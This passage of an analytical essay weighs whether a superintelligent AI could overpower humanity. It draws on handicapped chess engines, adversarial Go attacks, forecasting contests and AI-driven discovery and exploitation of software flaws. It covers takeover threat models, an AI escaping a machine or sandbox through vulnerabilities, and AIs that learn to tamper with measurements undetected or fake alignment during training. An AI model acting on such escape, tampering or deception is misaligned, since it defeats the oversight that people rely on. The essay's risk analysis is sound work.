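None of these replies shows that a more intelligent AI would defeat humanity. People would start with control of the armies, the power stations and the computers the AI runs on. In chess, we can measure how much skill can make up for a disadvantage like this by having the stronger player start with pieces missing.

*When do brains beat brawn in chess?* describes games that its author, an amateur with an estimated rating of 1100, played against the engine Stockfish in 2023. The rating formula gave the author one chance in 1.3 million of winning on equal terms. When Stockfish started without its queen, the author won nine games out of ten by avoiding blunders and exchanging pieces until few were left. Stockfish won about half the games when it started without two bishops, and lost only about one in 50 when it started without a rook. The author concluded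 that people might defeat a far more intelligent AI if they discovered it early enough, perhaps with help from a weaker AI that they could control.

Later results undercut the experiment. Stockfish plays as if its opponent will find the best replies, so it doesn't set traps for weak players, and its developers did not train it to start without a queen. Volunteers have since trained versions of another engine, Leela Chess Zero, to play with pieces missing. The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025) reports that in 2025 one of these versions started each game without a knight and still beat Hikaru Nakamura, then second in the world, 14–2 in fast online games.

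People do better against a chess engine when they have time to think. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes 31 games in which the engine played without a rook and its opponents had at least 90 minutes each. Against strong players with an average rating of 2166, the engine won 18 games, drew eight and lost five. Everyone who beat it had an accuracy score of at least 97 per cent. The organisers estimate that an international master, rated about 2400, would break even at this speed. In games lasting a few minutes, with the same handicap, the engine had won 39, drawn 11 and lost nine against players from the world's top 50.

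The value of skill also depends on how many options a player has. A commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* who had played only about 15 ordinary games of chess reports beating the engine, after several losses, when it started without its bishops and knights. The engine had so few possible moves that the commenter could check each one for danger. A real conflict offers far more options than chess, including deception and new technology, which favours the more intelligent side. But people's initial advantage in resources could also be much larger than an extra queen.

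A side that needs only to avoid losing also has an easier task. In another challenge, the engine started without its queen and the human without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela odds challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that participants found draws fairly easy to get because the engine would usually allow the position to repeat while it was still far behind. If people could keep control of the world without destroying a hostile AI, the equivalent of a draw might be enough for them.

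Intractability can even help the weaker side. Wang and colleagues reasoned that KataGo must have weak spots because perfect play in Go is intractable, and they trained an opponent to find them. It won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman strength, with less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The opponent lost even to amateurs, but it beat KataGo by luring it into letting a large ring of stones get captured. Human experts learned to beat several superhuman programs with the same trick. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes a version of KataGo trained to resist this attack. A slightly modified attacker beat it again after extra training that used 8 per cent as much computing power as the defence.

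This is evidence that a machine can be far better than people in ordinary play and still have a fatal weakness. But to find it, the researchers needed a fixed copy of KataGo for their program to practise against. People facing a superintelligence might not have such a copy, and the superintelligence could also search for weaknesses in their defences.

The essay *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* argues that an AI wouldn't need godlike competence to threaten humanity, but its author admits that nobody knows how competent it would need to be. Branwen says that anyone who argues that computational limits constrain AI's power must connect the performance of algorithms to performance on real tasks, and then to economic and military outcomes. Anyone who claims that AI's advantage would be decisive must make the same connection, which neither Aaronson nor Branwen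 does.

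## The view that AI will excel at engineering but not at long-term strategy

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman take a position between the two views above. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"* (2022), they accept that an AI could one day far outperform everyone alive today in many fields. They doubt that it could use this ability to take control, because they expect its lead over humans to be large in work such as engineering but small in long-term strategy. They expect the small lead in strategy mainly because the distant future is unpredictable, which is a different limit from NP-hardness.

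### People with AI tools against an AI with plans

Barak and Edelman classify goals by how much planning they require and how soon someone can judge the result. Winning a chess game, designing a bridge and writing software are short-term goals, because people can assess the product on its own merits. Maximising a company's market value over a decade and taking over the world are long-term goals. They involve many people and long periods, and nobody can confidently assess a strategy for reaching them until someone has carried it out.

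They put engineers, scientists and artists in the short-term group and the leaders of companies and countries in the long-term one. A reader of their blog objected that mathematicians may follow a research programme for years before anyone knows whether it will work, while many politicians think only about the next election. This objection makes the division between occupations less clear, but it doesn't undermine the distinction between short-term and long-term goals.

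Stories about AI takeover often describe a battle between an AI and unaided humans. Barak and Edelman reply that people will have AI tools too. The contest that matters is therefore between people assisted by short-term AIs and an AI with long-term goals, which may have short-term tools of its own. They suggest imagining two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers, the other run entirely by AI. On their account, humanity loses control only if two hypotheses are both true:

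- There will be a powerful AI that has long-term goals.
- In several key domains, only AIs with long-term goals will be powerful.

They grant for the sake of argument that someone could build a successful long-term AI, and criticize the second hypothesis instead. If it is false, a country or company can restrict itself to short-term AIs without falling far behind. But a loss of control may not require so strong a hypothesis. One commenter pointed out that even if long-term AIs were only mildly more powerful, competition could still lead nearly everyone to adopt them.

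Barak and Edelman also distinguish an AI adviser from an AI chief executive. The adviser explains how each decision would improve something people can measure, such as how selling a product at a loss would raise market share. The chief executive pursues a strategy that people have to trust blindly, like a queen sacrifice in chess that only an enormous tree of possible moves and replies can justify. Complexity theory makes part of this contrast precise. For a problem in NP, anyone can quickly check a solution once a machine has found it. There may be no quick way to check that a queen sacrifice wins, because a proof has to cover every reply the opponent could make.

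### How chaos limits foresight

The case against AI excelling at long-term strategy is that predictions become less accurate over longer horizons. Barak and Edelman expect a forecaster's error to grow with the time horizon until it levels off at the error of some simple rule, such as predicting average weather for the season. A sophisticated model can beat the simple rule by a wide margin at moderate horizons, but its advantage eventually disappears. They cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who advises forecasters to skip questions that are very easy or hopelessly hard and work on those in between. In their view, long-term plans for companies and countries mostly depend on hopelessly hard predictions, so elaborate strategies of move and countermove are seldom worthwhile.

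They call such systems chaotic in a loose sense, meaning that small differences at the start lead to large differences later. Suppose a measurement error of size $\delta_0$ doubles every d days, and a forecast becomes useless once the error reaches size $\Delta$. The forecast then lasts for

$$T = d \, \log_2 \frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}$$

days. If errors doubled every two days, measuring ten times more accurately would extend the forecast by less than a week, and measuring a thousand times more accurately would extend it by about 20 days. These diminishing returns have the same mathematical form as those in the knapsack problem.

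The obstacle to long-term forecasting is imperfect information rather than computational hardness. Suppose a number x between 0 and 1 is repeatedly replaced with $4x(1-x)$. Working out 30 rounds takes 90 arithmetic operations, which any calculator can do. Yet an error in the starting number roughly doubles each round on average, so someone who knows that number to one part in a billion can say almost nothing about the result after 30 rounds. A faster computer wouldn't help. In the travelling salesman problem, by contrast, the planner knows every distance exactly but may still be unable to compute the best route. If P equalled NP, a computer could find that route efficiently, but the 30-round forecast would be no better. Random noise that nobody can measure in advance limits forecasts in the same way. Barak and Edelman's argument therefore doesn't need the assumption that superintelligence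 cannot solve NP-hard problems, and isn't strengthened by it.

Progress in weather forecasting suggests that even a real limit on prediction may lie further away than it seems. For several decades the range of useful forecasts has grown by about a day per decade, so a five-day forecast became about as accurate as a four-day one had been ten years earlier. In the 2020s, AI models trained on past weather began to match or beat the best conventional models on many measures, including predictions of the paths of tropical storms. Computing power grew enormously over the same decades, so a gain of one day per decade fits the idea of diminishing returns. But the gain also shows that earlier models had not reached the limit, and an extra day of warning matters a great deal to a city deciding whether to evacuate before a hurricane.

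On the forum LessWrong, Vanessa Kosoy called the essay's argument a misuse of chaos theory. The theory shows that information about the starting point disappears in systems that stay within fixed bounds, but wealth and technology have kept growing and are still far from any limit. Barak replied that one can split such a system into a trend that simple models predict well and a chaotic part that amounts to noise in the long run.

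That answer is reasonable for forecasting the trend, but a strategist wants to change the trend. A company that wants to grow can choose actions that help in most possible futures and revise its plans as events unfold, without predicting the year its rival will fail. Similarly, a driver can cross a continent without knowing where any other car will be in an hour. An AI that made slightly better decisions every week could build up a large lead over ten years without seeing more than a few weeks ahead.

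### What chief executives' test scores can show

Barak and Edelman also offer evidence about people. Economists had matched Swedish men's scores on the cognitive tests they took on entering the army with their later occupations. The table gives some of the results that Barak and Edelman reproduce.

| Occupation | Average test score (standard deviations above the mean) | Yearly earnings (thousand kronor) |
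|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Medical doctors | 1.2 | 640 |

Barak and Edelman think that AI's main advantage over people will be in processing large amounts of information quickly, a skill that cognitive tests roughly measure. If that skill were the key to leadership, they argue, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent of scorers. But the average head of a large Swedish company scores only about as high as the top fifth of men. Doctors score higher than the heads of large companies but earn a third as much. Companies might do better with cleverer executives, but Barak and Edelman find this implausible given how much companies already pay them.

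This evidence is weak even about people. The scores rise with the size of the company, which suggests that ability matters. A commenter on LessWrong also noted that if success depends on charisma, luck and emotional intelligence as well, selecting for them lowers the average test score of successful people, even if intelligence is very useful.

A simple model shows how strong this effect can be. It assumes that performance as an executive has a correlation of only 0.25 with test scores and otherwise depends on unrelated traits. If companies picked the best performer out of every thousand people, their executives would be 3.4 standard deviations above the mean in performance but only 0.84 in test scores, almost exactly the figure for large Swedish companies. If the same linear relationship held for a machine 20 standard deviations above the human mean in the tested ability and average in everything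 else, its performance would be five standard deviations above the mean, a level that about one person in 3.5 million reaches. Nobody knows whether the relationship stays linear that far, and the Swedish scores are equally compatible with enormous gains beyond the human range and with none.

Another commenter took the essay to claim that people are already close to the best possible performance at long-term strategy, so that even a "Jupiter brain", a computer the size of a planet, could hardly do better as a chief executive. The commenter allowed that this might be stronger than what Barak and Edelman meant. But something close to it must be true for their argument to cover superintelligence as well as AIs slightly better than people. Forecasting contests can test part of this claim, but test scores can't establish it.

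### AI against expert forecasters

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend a similar claim in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that machines beat people so decisively at chess because of speed, which matters in few real tasks. In many other areas they expect a high "irreducible error", which no forecaster can avoid because events are partly random, and they think people already perform close to that limit. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

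Researchers often measure forecasts by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. If the best available evidence supports a probability p, even a perfect forecaster has an expected score of $p(1-p)$, called the irreducible error. For an event with a 90 per cent chance, this is 0.09. Nobody can calculate the irreducible error from a forecaster's results alone, because it depends on how uncertain the questions really were.

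In October 2025, superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, still forecast better than AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that they scored 0.081 on the institute's ForecastBench test, where lower scores are better, against 0.101 for the best AI model. It projected that AI would catch up in late 2026. By July 2026, the institute had concluded in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems probably had.

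The superforecasters in that comparison made their predictions in 2024, and the institute extrapolated statistically from them to later questions. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that this compares improving machines with a fixed human baseline. The company has a financial interest in the answer, but the institute also says that the extrapolation grows less reliable with time.

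Contests on the forecasting site Metaculus avoid this problem because people and AIs answer the same questions at the same time. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with one of the ten best AI systems. The AI team trailed by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 that summer. The summer gap could easily be due to chance, though four of the professionals still ranked above every individual AI. Robert de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He reverses that judgement in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), noting that AIs held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup in August.

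So far this is compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not pull far ahead of people, since they did not rule out its catching up. But when AI first matches people, its performance doesn't show whether it has reached a ceiling or will keep improving. The blogger Scott Alexander, who usually disagrees with the pair, calls forecasting a great test case in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026). If AI forecasting levels off near the best human level, that would be some reason to expect the same in persuasion and research. Alexander expected the answer to be fairly clear within a year and decisive within two.

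Market prices offer another hint about the ceiling. On some ForecastBench questions, forecasters see the current price on a prediction market, where traders bet on events. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 human and AI entrants had reliably beaten the price shown to them. This is what we would expect if the error in market prices were close to the irreducible error. But the test would also miss a small advantage, because with 527 entrants, only a very strong result can be distinguished from luck.

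Some AI developers report otherwise. One told Alexander that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. Alexander believes this but attributes such profits partly to speed and diligence, since an AI can look for mispriced bets in hundreds of markets every week. An AI could therefore gain a great deal from forecasting without being more accurate than the best people on any single question.

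The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) argues, in reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, that a plateau in human performance need not be a natural limit. People's accuracy at predicting the shapes of proteins had levelled off at about 40 per cent before DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90. The example is good evidence against inferring a limit from a plateau, but it's a poor guide to how much political forecasts can improve, because a protein's sequence contains most of the information about its shape, whereas much of what will decide an election may not have happened yet.

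These contests also cover only part of what a strategist does. Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI now equals or beats the best people on traditional questions, such as who will win an election, but that researchers still need to find out how well this carries over to other kinds of question. One such kind is the conditional forecast, such as how a Democratic victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. Strategy depends on conditional forecasts because choosing between two plans means comparing what would happen under each. There is also little data on questions that take decades to resolve. AI has therefore removed one human advantage in strategy, but nobody has yet shown that it can plan better than people over many years.

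### Whether a takeover needs long-term strategy

AI might not need to be much better than people at long-term planning to be dangerous. A commenter on LessWrong replied that such an AI would make short-term plans in areas where it had an advantage, such as using its engineering skill to break into computer networks. Barak and Edelman themselves expect AI to surpass people at hacking and to do much of the work in technology research. If they are right about strategy, their argument counts heavily against scenarios in which an AI manipulates world events through an intricate plan lasting decades, but only slightly against a fast attack by an AI with better technical skills.

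Barak and Edelman argue that people would have equally skilled short-term AIs to defend them against a fast attack. This only works if those AIs do what people want. Barak and Edelman expect them to, because they think training on short tasks is unlikely to produce long-term goals. They say training directly on long tasks is difficult, since an AI rewarded only at the end may seldom get that far. If each step had a 5 per cent chance of leading to a dead end, the AI would get through 100 steps only 0.6 per cent of the time. So they expect developers to train powerful AIs on short tasks, and a system that learns to maximise its score on each task separately has no reason to sacrifice one score to raise later ones. For example, an AI that writes code wouldn't write a faulty test today to help tomorrow's code pass.

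The most detailed reply on LessWrong describes two ways in which short tasks could still produce long-term goals. In one, an AI learns to get good scores by tampering with the measurements. Its developers discover this later and penalise it, which could teach the AI either not to tamper at all or to tamper only in ways that no one would ever notice. An AI that learned to avoid detection would be looking much further ahead than its original task required. In the other, an AI happens to acquire a long-term goal during training and performs well so that its developers won't change that goal. During training, it would look the same as an AI that cared only about the task.

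One of the essay's authors found this kind of deception plausible but answered that it would have to happen extremely consistently for the second hypothesis to be true. If only some AIs became deceptive, people could still rely on the others. The commenter agreed that this would be a much better situation but doubted that people could tell which AIs were deceptive.

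## Finding software flaws without analysing every program

A fast attack on computer networks is one of the dangers that Barak and Edelman's argument leaves largely open. Such attacks often rely on vulnerabilities, mistakes in software that let an attacker crash a program, steal data or take over a computer. An attacker can find vulnerabilities without analysing every program, even though computability theory rules out any method that finds every mistake in every program. The complexity theorist who debated Branwen in 2016 listed finding bugs among the problems that are hard in practice, but in 2026 AI systems were finding vulnerabilities much faster than people could repair them.

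### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given property of run-time behaviour, such as never crashing or never deleting a file. This holds for any such property that some programs have and others lack.

The proof relies on the halting problem, which Turing showed to be undecidable. A short program can simulate another program, A, and delete every file on the computer if the simulation finishes. This program is safe exactly when A runs forever. A tool that could determine whether every such program is safe could therefore determine whether any given A ever stops, which no algorithm can do.

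A tool can still classify many programs correctly. It can also avoid approving dangerous programs by approving only those it can prove safe, though it will then reject some harmless ones.

### Why one crash is enough

The theorem is a bigger problem for defenders than for attackers. A defender who certifies a program as safe makes a claim about every possible input, whereas an attacker needs only one input that makes one program misbehave. That input is a witness, and the attacker can confirm it by running the program. A search that tried all inputs for longer and longer running times would eventually find any crash that exists, but in general it could never prove that there is none.

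An attacker can't wait forever, so the limit that matters is intractability. Consider the question of whether any input of at most n bits crashes a program within T steps. If T is at most a fixed power of n, this question is in NP, because anyone can check a proposed input by running the program for T steps. It is also NP-complete, because a programmer could write a program that reads values for the variables in a 3-SAT formula and crashes if they make the formula true. Finding an input that crashes this program means solving the formula, and under the hardness assumption no machine can do that efficiently for every formula. Trying every input is also infeasible, since a 100-byte input has about $10^{241}$ possible values.

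Programmers rarely put hard 3-SAT formulas in their code, however. They write programs that colleagues have to understand and maintain, and the mistakes in them often have much simpler triggers. Security researchers look for these triggers by testing programs on random inputs, using satisfiability solvers and, more recently, having language models read the code.

### Random testing

Random testing, or fuzzing, goes back to a 1990 proposal by Miller and colleagues, according to *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025). A fuzzer can find flaws without anyone having to understand how the program works. It feeds the program huge numbers of generated inputs and checks for crashes. Many modern fuzzers also keep any input that reaches a new part of the code and make small changes to it for the next batch, which gradually takes them deeper into the program.

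Fuzzing stalls when random inputs almost never meet the condition needed to reach a flaw. If the program first checks that part of the input equals a particular 32-bit number, a random guess succeeds about once in 4.3 billion tries, or once every 50 days or so at a thousand tries a second. With a 64-bit number, it would take about 585 million years at the same rate.

Returns also diminish without such obstacles. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* cites a seven-day experiment in which the amount of code reached grew roughly as the logarithm of time. *UltraFuzz* (2020) cites a related empirical law from Böhme and colleagues, that finding linearly more bugs in the same time takes exponentially more machines. This pattern, also seen in the knapsack problem, supports critics who expect extra computing power to help little. *UltraFuzz* found that well-coordinated machines speed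 up fuzzing more than in proportion to their number, but that result bears mainly on how fast they find the same bugs, not on the exponential increase in machines needed to find more.

The law describes what happens when someone keeps applying one method to the same software. *Fuzzing at Scale* (2024) points out that finding some bug in a large set of programs takes much less effort than finding a deeply hidden one in a small set. An attacker who will settle for any vulnerable computer can therefore switch to other programs as soon as flaws become harder to find. An AI trying to escape from a particular computer could not do this, because it would need a flaw in the software on that machine.

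### Satisfiability solvers

A solver works on a program's logic instead of running the program on one input after another. *Software Verification with CPAchecker 3.0* (2024) describes bounded model checking, in which a tool writes out each loop a fixed number of times and translates the result into a formula. The formula has a solution exactly when some input leads to an error within that many iterations, and the tool can use the solution to trace the path to the error. Cook and Levin used this kind of translation to prove 3-SAT NP-complete.

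Fixing the number of rounds makes the question decidable, as *Unbounded Software Model Checking with Incremental SAT-Solving* (2018) explains, but it also limits what the tool can find. *CBMC* (2023), which describes a checker for C programs, includes an example in which the checker misses an error with one round and catches it with two.

Symbolic execution is a related method that treats the input as unknown and follows one path through the program at a time, collecting the conditions an input must meet to stay on that path. A solver then looks for an input that meets them all. This easily gets past the 64-bit check that random testing fails to pass, because matching the required number is one of the conditions. However, *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques* (2016) says the number of paths can grow exponentially with the number of branches. Thirty yes-or-no branches in a row can produce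 a billion paths, and a loop that depends on the input may produce infinitely many.

Solving the conditions is also slow, and *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (2025) calls it the method's main bottleneck. Researchers ease both problems by running the program normally on a real input and exploring only paths close to that run. This makes the search incomplete, which matters much less for finding one flaw than for showing that there are none.

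These methods depend on solvers performing better on real code than in the theoretical worst case. Most modern solvers set variables one at a time and follow the consequences. When they reach a contradiction, they add a clause that rules out the combination of values that caused it. Singh, Vinyals and Ganesh (2026) note in *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers* that such solvers routinely handle formulas with millions of variables from hardware and software checking. Engineers used them to help validate parts of Intel's Core i7 processor, according to *An Atypical Survey of Typical-Case Heuristic Algorithms* (2012). Yet *Community Structure in Industrial SAT Instances* (2016) observes that they fail on most random formulas at much smaller sizes.

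Nobody fully understands why practical formulas are so much easier. Singh and colleagues suggest that a solver can work through some of them in chunks, carrying forward only a short summary of what it has learned. They proved that an idealised solver can show in polynomial time that a formula has no solution, provided the formula splits up in a suitable way. They also proved that certain formulas used to check arithmetic circuits split up like this.

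These solvers still struggle with other formulas that people find trivial. One describes putting n + 1 pigeons into n holes with no two sharing a hole. This is obviously impossible, but the solvers' proofs of it grow exponentially with n. So satisfiability is sometimes hard in practice, but not often enough to stop security researchers from using solvers routinely, as *Complexity no Bar to AI* notes.

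### Language models that read code

Before 2025, people relied largely on reading the source code and reasoning about it to find the flaws that fuzzers missed. Language models can now do this too. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tested a model it had withheld from general release. The model first rated each file in a project from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain interesting bugs. Separate copies then took different files, starting with the highest-rated. Each copy read the code, guessed what might be wrong and ran the program to check. A final copy filtered out trivial reports.

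One flaw it found was in FFmpeg, a video library that researchers have fuzzed intensively. The flaw appears only when a single frame has tens of thousands of separate parts. Ordinary frames have a handful, so random changes to ordinary files are very unlikely to trigger it. A bounded checker would probably have to write out a loop tens of thousands of times. But a reader can notice that two parts of the code rely on different assumptions about how large a count can become. Carlini and colleagues say that every fuzzer and human reviewer had missed the flaw since 2010.

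Language models are weaker at finding flaws that can't be confirmed automatically. Standard tools detect memory errors like the one in FFmpeg as the program runs. But a program that gives a user the wrong permissions may not crash, so someone has to judge whether its behaviour is a mistake. A model's failure to find a flaw also doesn't show that the code is sound, since another run might find one.

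### What AI has found, and at what cost

Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that searches for unknown vulnerabilities, found a memory flaw in the database program SQLite in 2024. ITPro's *Google’s Big Sleep AI model just found a zero-day vulnerability* reports that Google believes this was the first public case of an AI agent finding an exploitable flaw of that type in widely used software. In July 2025 Google Cloud announced that Big Sleep had helped identify another SQLite flaw, known only to attackers, who were about to use it. SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability* notes that Google refused to explain how it had stopped them, so outsiders can't tell how much the AI contributed.

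A contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA gives better evidence, because the organisers could check the results against a known set of flaws. In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, seven teams' automated systems searched 54 million lines of real code to which the organisers had added 63 flaws. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 of the added flaws, or 86 per cent, compared with 37 per cent in the semifinal a year earlier, and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws that were already in the code.

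DARPA gives the average cost as about $152 per task. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that this average covers all successful submissions, including repairs and assessments of bug reports, so it is not the cost of finding a new flaw. The presentation also shows that the teams spent $359,000 in total, which is about $5,000 for each of the 72 different flaws. That figure overstates what a single searcher would pay, because seven teams were searching the same code and the total includes the cost of repairs.

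Costs in 2026 were lower. Carlini and colleagues spent less than $20,000 running Anthropic's model about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The most serious flaw it found was 27 years old. The run that found it cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The other runs produced several dozen more findings, so each finding probably cost a few hundred dollars on average, not counting the human work of checking it. APNIC's *The day after the zero-days* (2026) puts the price of one AI code audit at tens to low hundreds of dollars.

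Anthropic has a commercial interest in impressive results, but others have reported similar ones. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* says that an earlier Claude model led to fixes for 22 security bugs in one version of Firefox, and Mythos Preview to fixes for 271 in a later one. Virtualization Review's *Black Hat USA 2026 Research Roundup* (2026) describes an automated system that confirmed 14,090 flaws in 3,915 open-source projects in two months, 99.4 per cent of them previously unreported.

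Better ways of using a model can matter as much as a better model. According to the security site WeLiveSecurity, Yan Shoshitaishvili and undergraduates at Arizona State University used older GPT models to look for flaws in Linux's core code. They found about 300 at first, about 600 after organising the models' work differently, and about 1,000 after also training the models on the properties of known flaws. Mythos had reportedly found 479. The team's gains did not require a faster method for solving satisfiability.

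### From a flaw to a break-in

Many flaws do no more than crash a program, but AI has also improved quickly at turning flaws into working attacks. Carlini and colleagues gave an earlier Claude model several hundred attempts to exploit flaws in Firefox that Mozilla had already fixed, and it succeeded twice. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. But it failed to build a working attack from a flaw it found in a virtual machine monitor, software that keeps untrusted programs separate from the computer they run on. This matters for containing AI, because developers often run AI agents inside such barriers.

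Breaking into an organisation usually means getting through a series of machines. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated attack on a company network with 32 steps, which it estimates would take people 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview completed all the steps in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done, and completed 22 steps on average. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a month later, a newer version finished in six of ten attempts and also completed a second simulation that the earlier version had failed to complete.

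Small improvements at each step greatly raise the chance of finishing a long chain like this. If the steps were independent and equally hard, a 30 per cent chance of completing all 32 would mean a success rate of 96.3 per cent at each step. Raising that rate to 98.4 per cent would double the chance of finishing.

The simulations were easier than many real networks, though. They had no defenders watching, and the model wasn't penalised for setting off alarms, so AISI says it can't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

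Criminals and governments have also started using AI in real attacks. Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026) reports that Google traced one attack on a previously unknown flaw to AI, and that Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, thinks there have probably been many more.

### The race to repair

Defenders can use the same tools, and they have one lasting advantage. Once they repair a flaw, no attacker can use it on the repaired software, as the security researcher Bruce Schneier explains in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (2026). Carlini and colleagues point out that people once worried fuzzers would mainly help attackers, but fuzzers are now a standard defensive tool. They expect language models to favour defenders in the long run too, after a difficult transition.

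AI has made finding flaws much faster but has not sped up repairs as much. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had repaired 97, according to figures Openwall (2026) copied from the company's public dashboard. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found it odd that they had repaired so few. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that maintainers were still early in the usual 90-day period before publication, that some repairs go unannounced and that many maintainers are overloaded. Some had asked the company to slow down.

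Later figures suggest that the 90-day period was not the main reason. By 2 November, according to Anthropic (2026), the company had reported 5,087 flaws and knew of 629 repairs. Even if all 629 were repairs to flaws reported by 22 May, more than five months earlier, they would cover only 39 per cent of the flaws reported by that date. Between the two dates, the number of flaws reported but not known to be repaired rose from 1,499 to 4,458.

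Most of the flaws Anthropic's models have flagged haven't reached a maintainer. The dashboard lists 37,966 candidates. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of these and judged 94.2 per cent to be real. Anthropic says this human checking limits the pace.

How quickly an organisation repairs flaws depends partly on whether it controls the code. Mozilla has its own engineers and could put 271 repairs into a single release. Volunteers maintain much open-source software, and they take two weeks on average to repair a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview. The systems in DARPA's contest took 45 minutes, but a maintainer also has to be confident that a repair won't break something else for users. Users then have to install the repair, and large organisations test updates first. Meanwhile, attackers can study the published repair to learn what was wrong with the old version, and AI has made that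 much faster too.

This delay matters to the argument that people's own AIs would protect them from a hostile one. Defensive AIs could find every flaw an attacker's AI could find and still fail to prevent an attack, because people hadn't yet fixed those flaws. The time needed to test and install repairs has little to do with NP-hardness. Better automatic repair could shorten it, but E&E News' *Cyber experts warn AI is overwhelming their response to system flaws* reports that in August US and British officials expected several "rocky" years.

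### Whether the flaws will run out

The long-run balance depends on how many flaws there are. Schneier once asked whether vulnerabilities are sparse, so that each repair makes software noticeably safer, or so dense that repairing a few makes no difference. Researchers can estimate the number by a method that biologists use to count frogs, which HackerOne's *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery* explains. If someone marks 41 frogs, later catches 62 and finds marks on 6 of them, the pond probably holds about

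$$N = \frac{41 \times 62}{6} \approx 424$$

frogs. Similarly, if two independent searches of a program turn up mostly the same flaws, few are likely to remain.

Some overlap has already appeared. The security company VulnCheck found that maintainers had fixed 18 of Anthropic's published findings before Anthropic reported them. But the frog method assumes every frog is equally easy to catch. If two AIs both find the easy flaws and miss the subtle ones, their results will overlap heavily however many subtle ones remain, and the method will underestimate the total number of flaws.

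*Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) models the rate at which flaws are found as a power law, which falls over time but has a long tail. The rate after t months is $Ct^{-\alpha}$, where C sets the starting rate and α sets how quickly finding flaws gets harder. The total number of flaws found levels off if α is greater than 1 and otherwise keeps growing. In the paper's projections, the simplest kind of fuzzer stops finding flaws within months, while more inventive methods still find them ten years later. So when one method stops finding flaws, other methods may still find more. Firefox fits this pattern, since Mythos Preview found hundreds of flaws soon after an earlier model had searched the browser.

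Mozilla is more hopeful, arguing that the number of defects is finite and that defenders can now find them all. Its engineers had seen no AI-discovered bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, which they attribute to Firefox being designed for people to understand. That is encouraging about the kinds of flaw that exist, but it doesn't show that any search has found every flaw, and Rice's theorem rules out a general test for when to stop searching. Mozilla also warns that code could become too complicated for people to follow as AI writes more of it.

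Errata Security's *Vulns are sparse, code is dense* (2016) probably gives the best answer to Schneier's question. Flaws may be sparse in any one program that experts examine closely, but there is an enormous amount of software, and programmers keep writing more. Browsers and major operating systems could therefore become very hard to attack while older and obscure programs stay vulnerable. Schneier is particularly worried about internet-connected devices and industrial equipment, including power grids and pipelines, because much of their software has no team to update it and some of it can't be updated at all.

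Even perfect software would leave attackers other ways in. Virtualization Review mentions research in which 75 per cent of completed investigations of security incidents involved identity or privilege, such as misused accounts. Schneier expects attackers who run out of software flaws to focus on stealing passwords and deceiving users.

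## Influencing people without predicting them exactly

Deceiving users means influencing people, who are much harder to predict than software. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he expected AI to become superhuman at persuasion well before general intelligence, as Tadepalli (2026) recalls in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* A persuader can often succeed by changing how a large group behaves on average. This is much easier than foreseeing exactly how each person will react, which might be impossible for lack of information.

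### Why averages are easier to shift

Suppose half the people who receive a message do what it asks, and a new version raises that to 52 per cent. Someone who predicts that a particular recipient of the new version will comply is right only 52 per cent of the time, hardly better than a coin toss. But if the new version goes to ten million people, about 200,000 more of them will comply. If people decide independently, chance will rarely move the total by more than about 3,000.

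The sender can discover which version works better by sending each to a random group. Researchers usually accept a 5 per cent risk of seeing a difference where none exists, and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one. For response rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of people needed per version is then about

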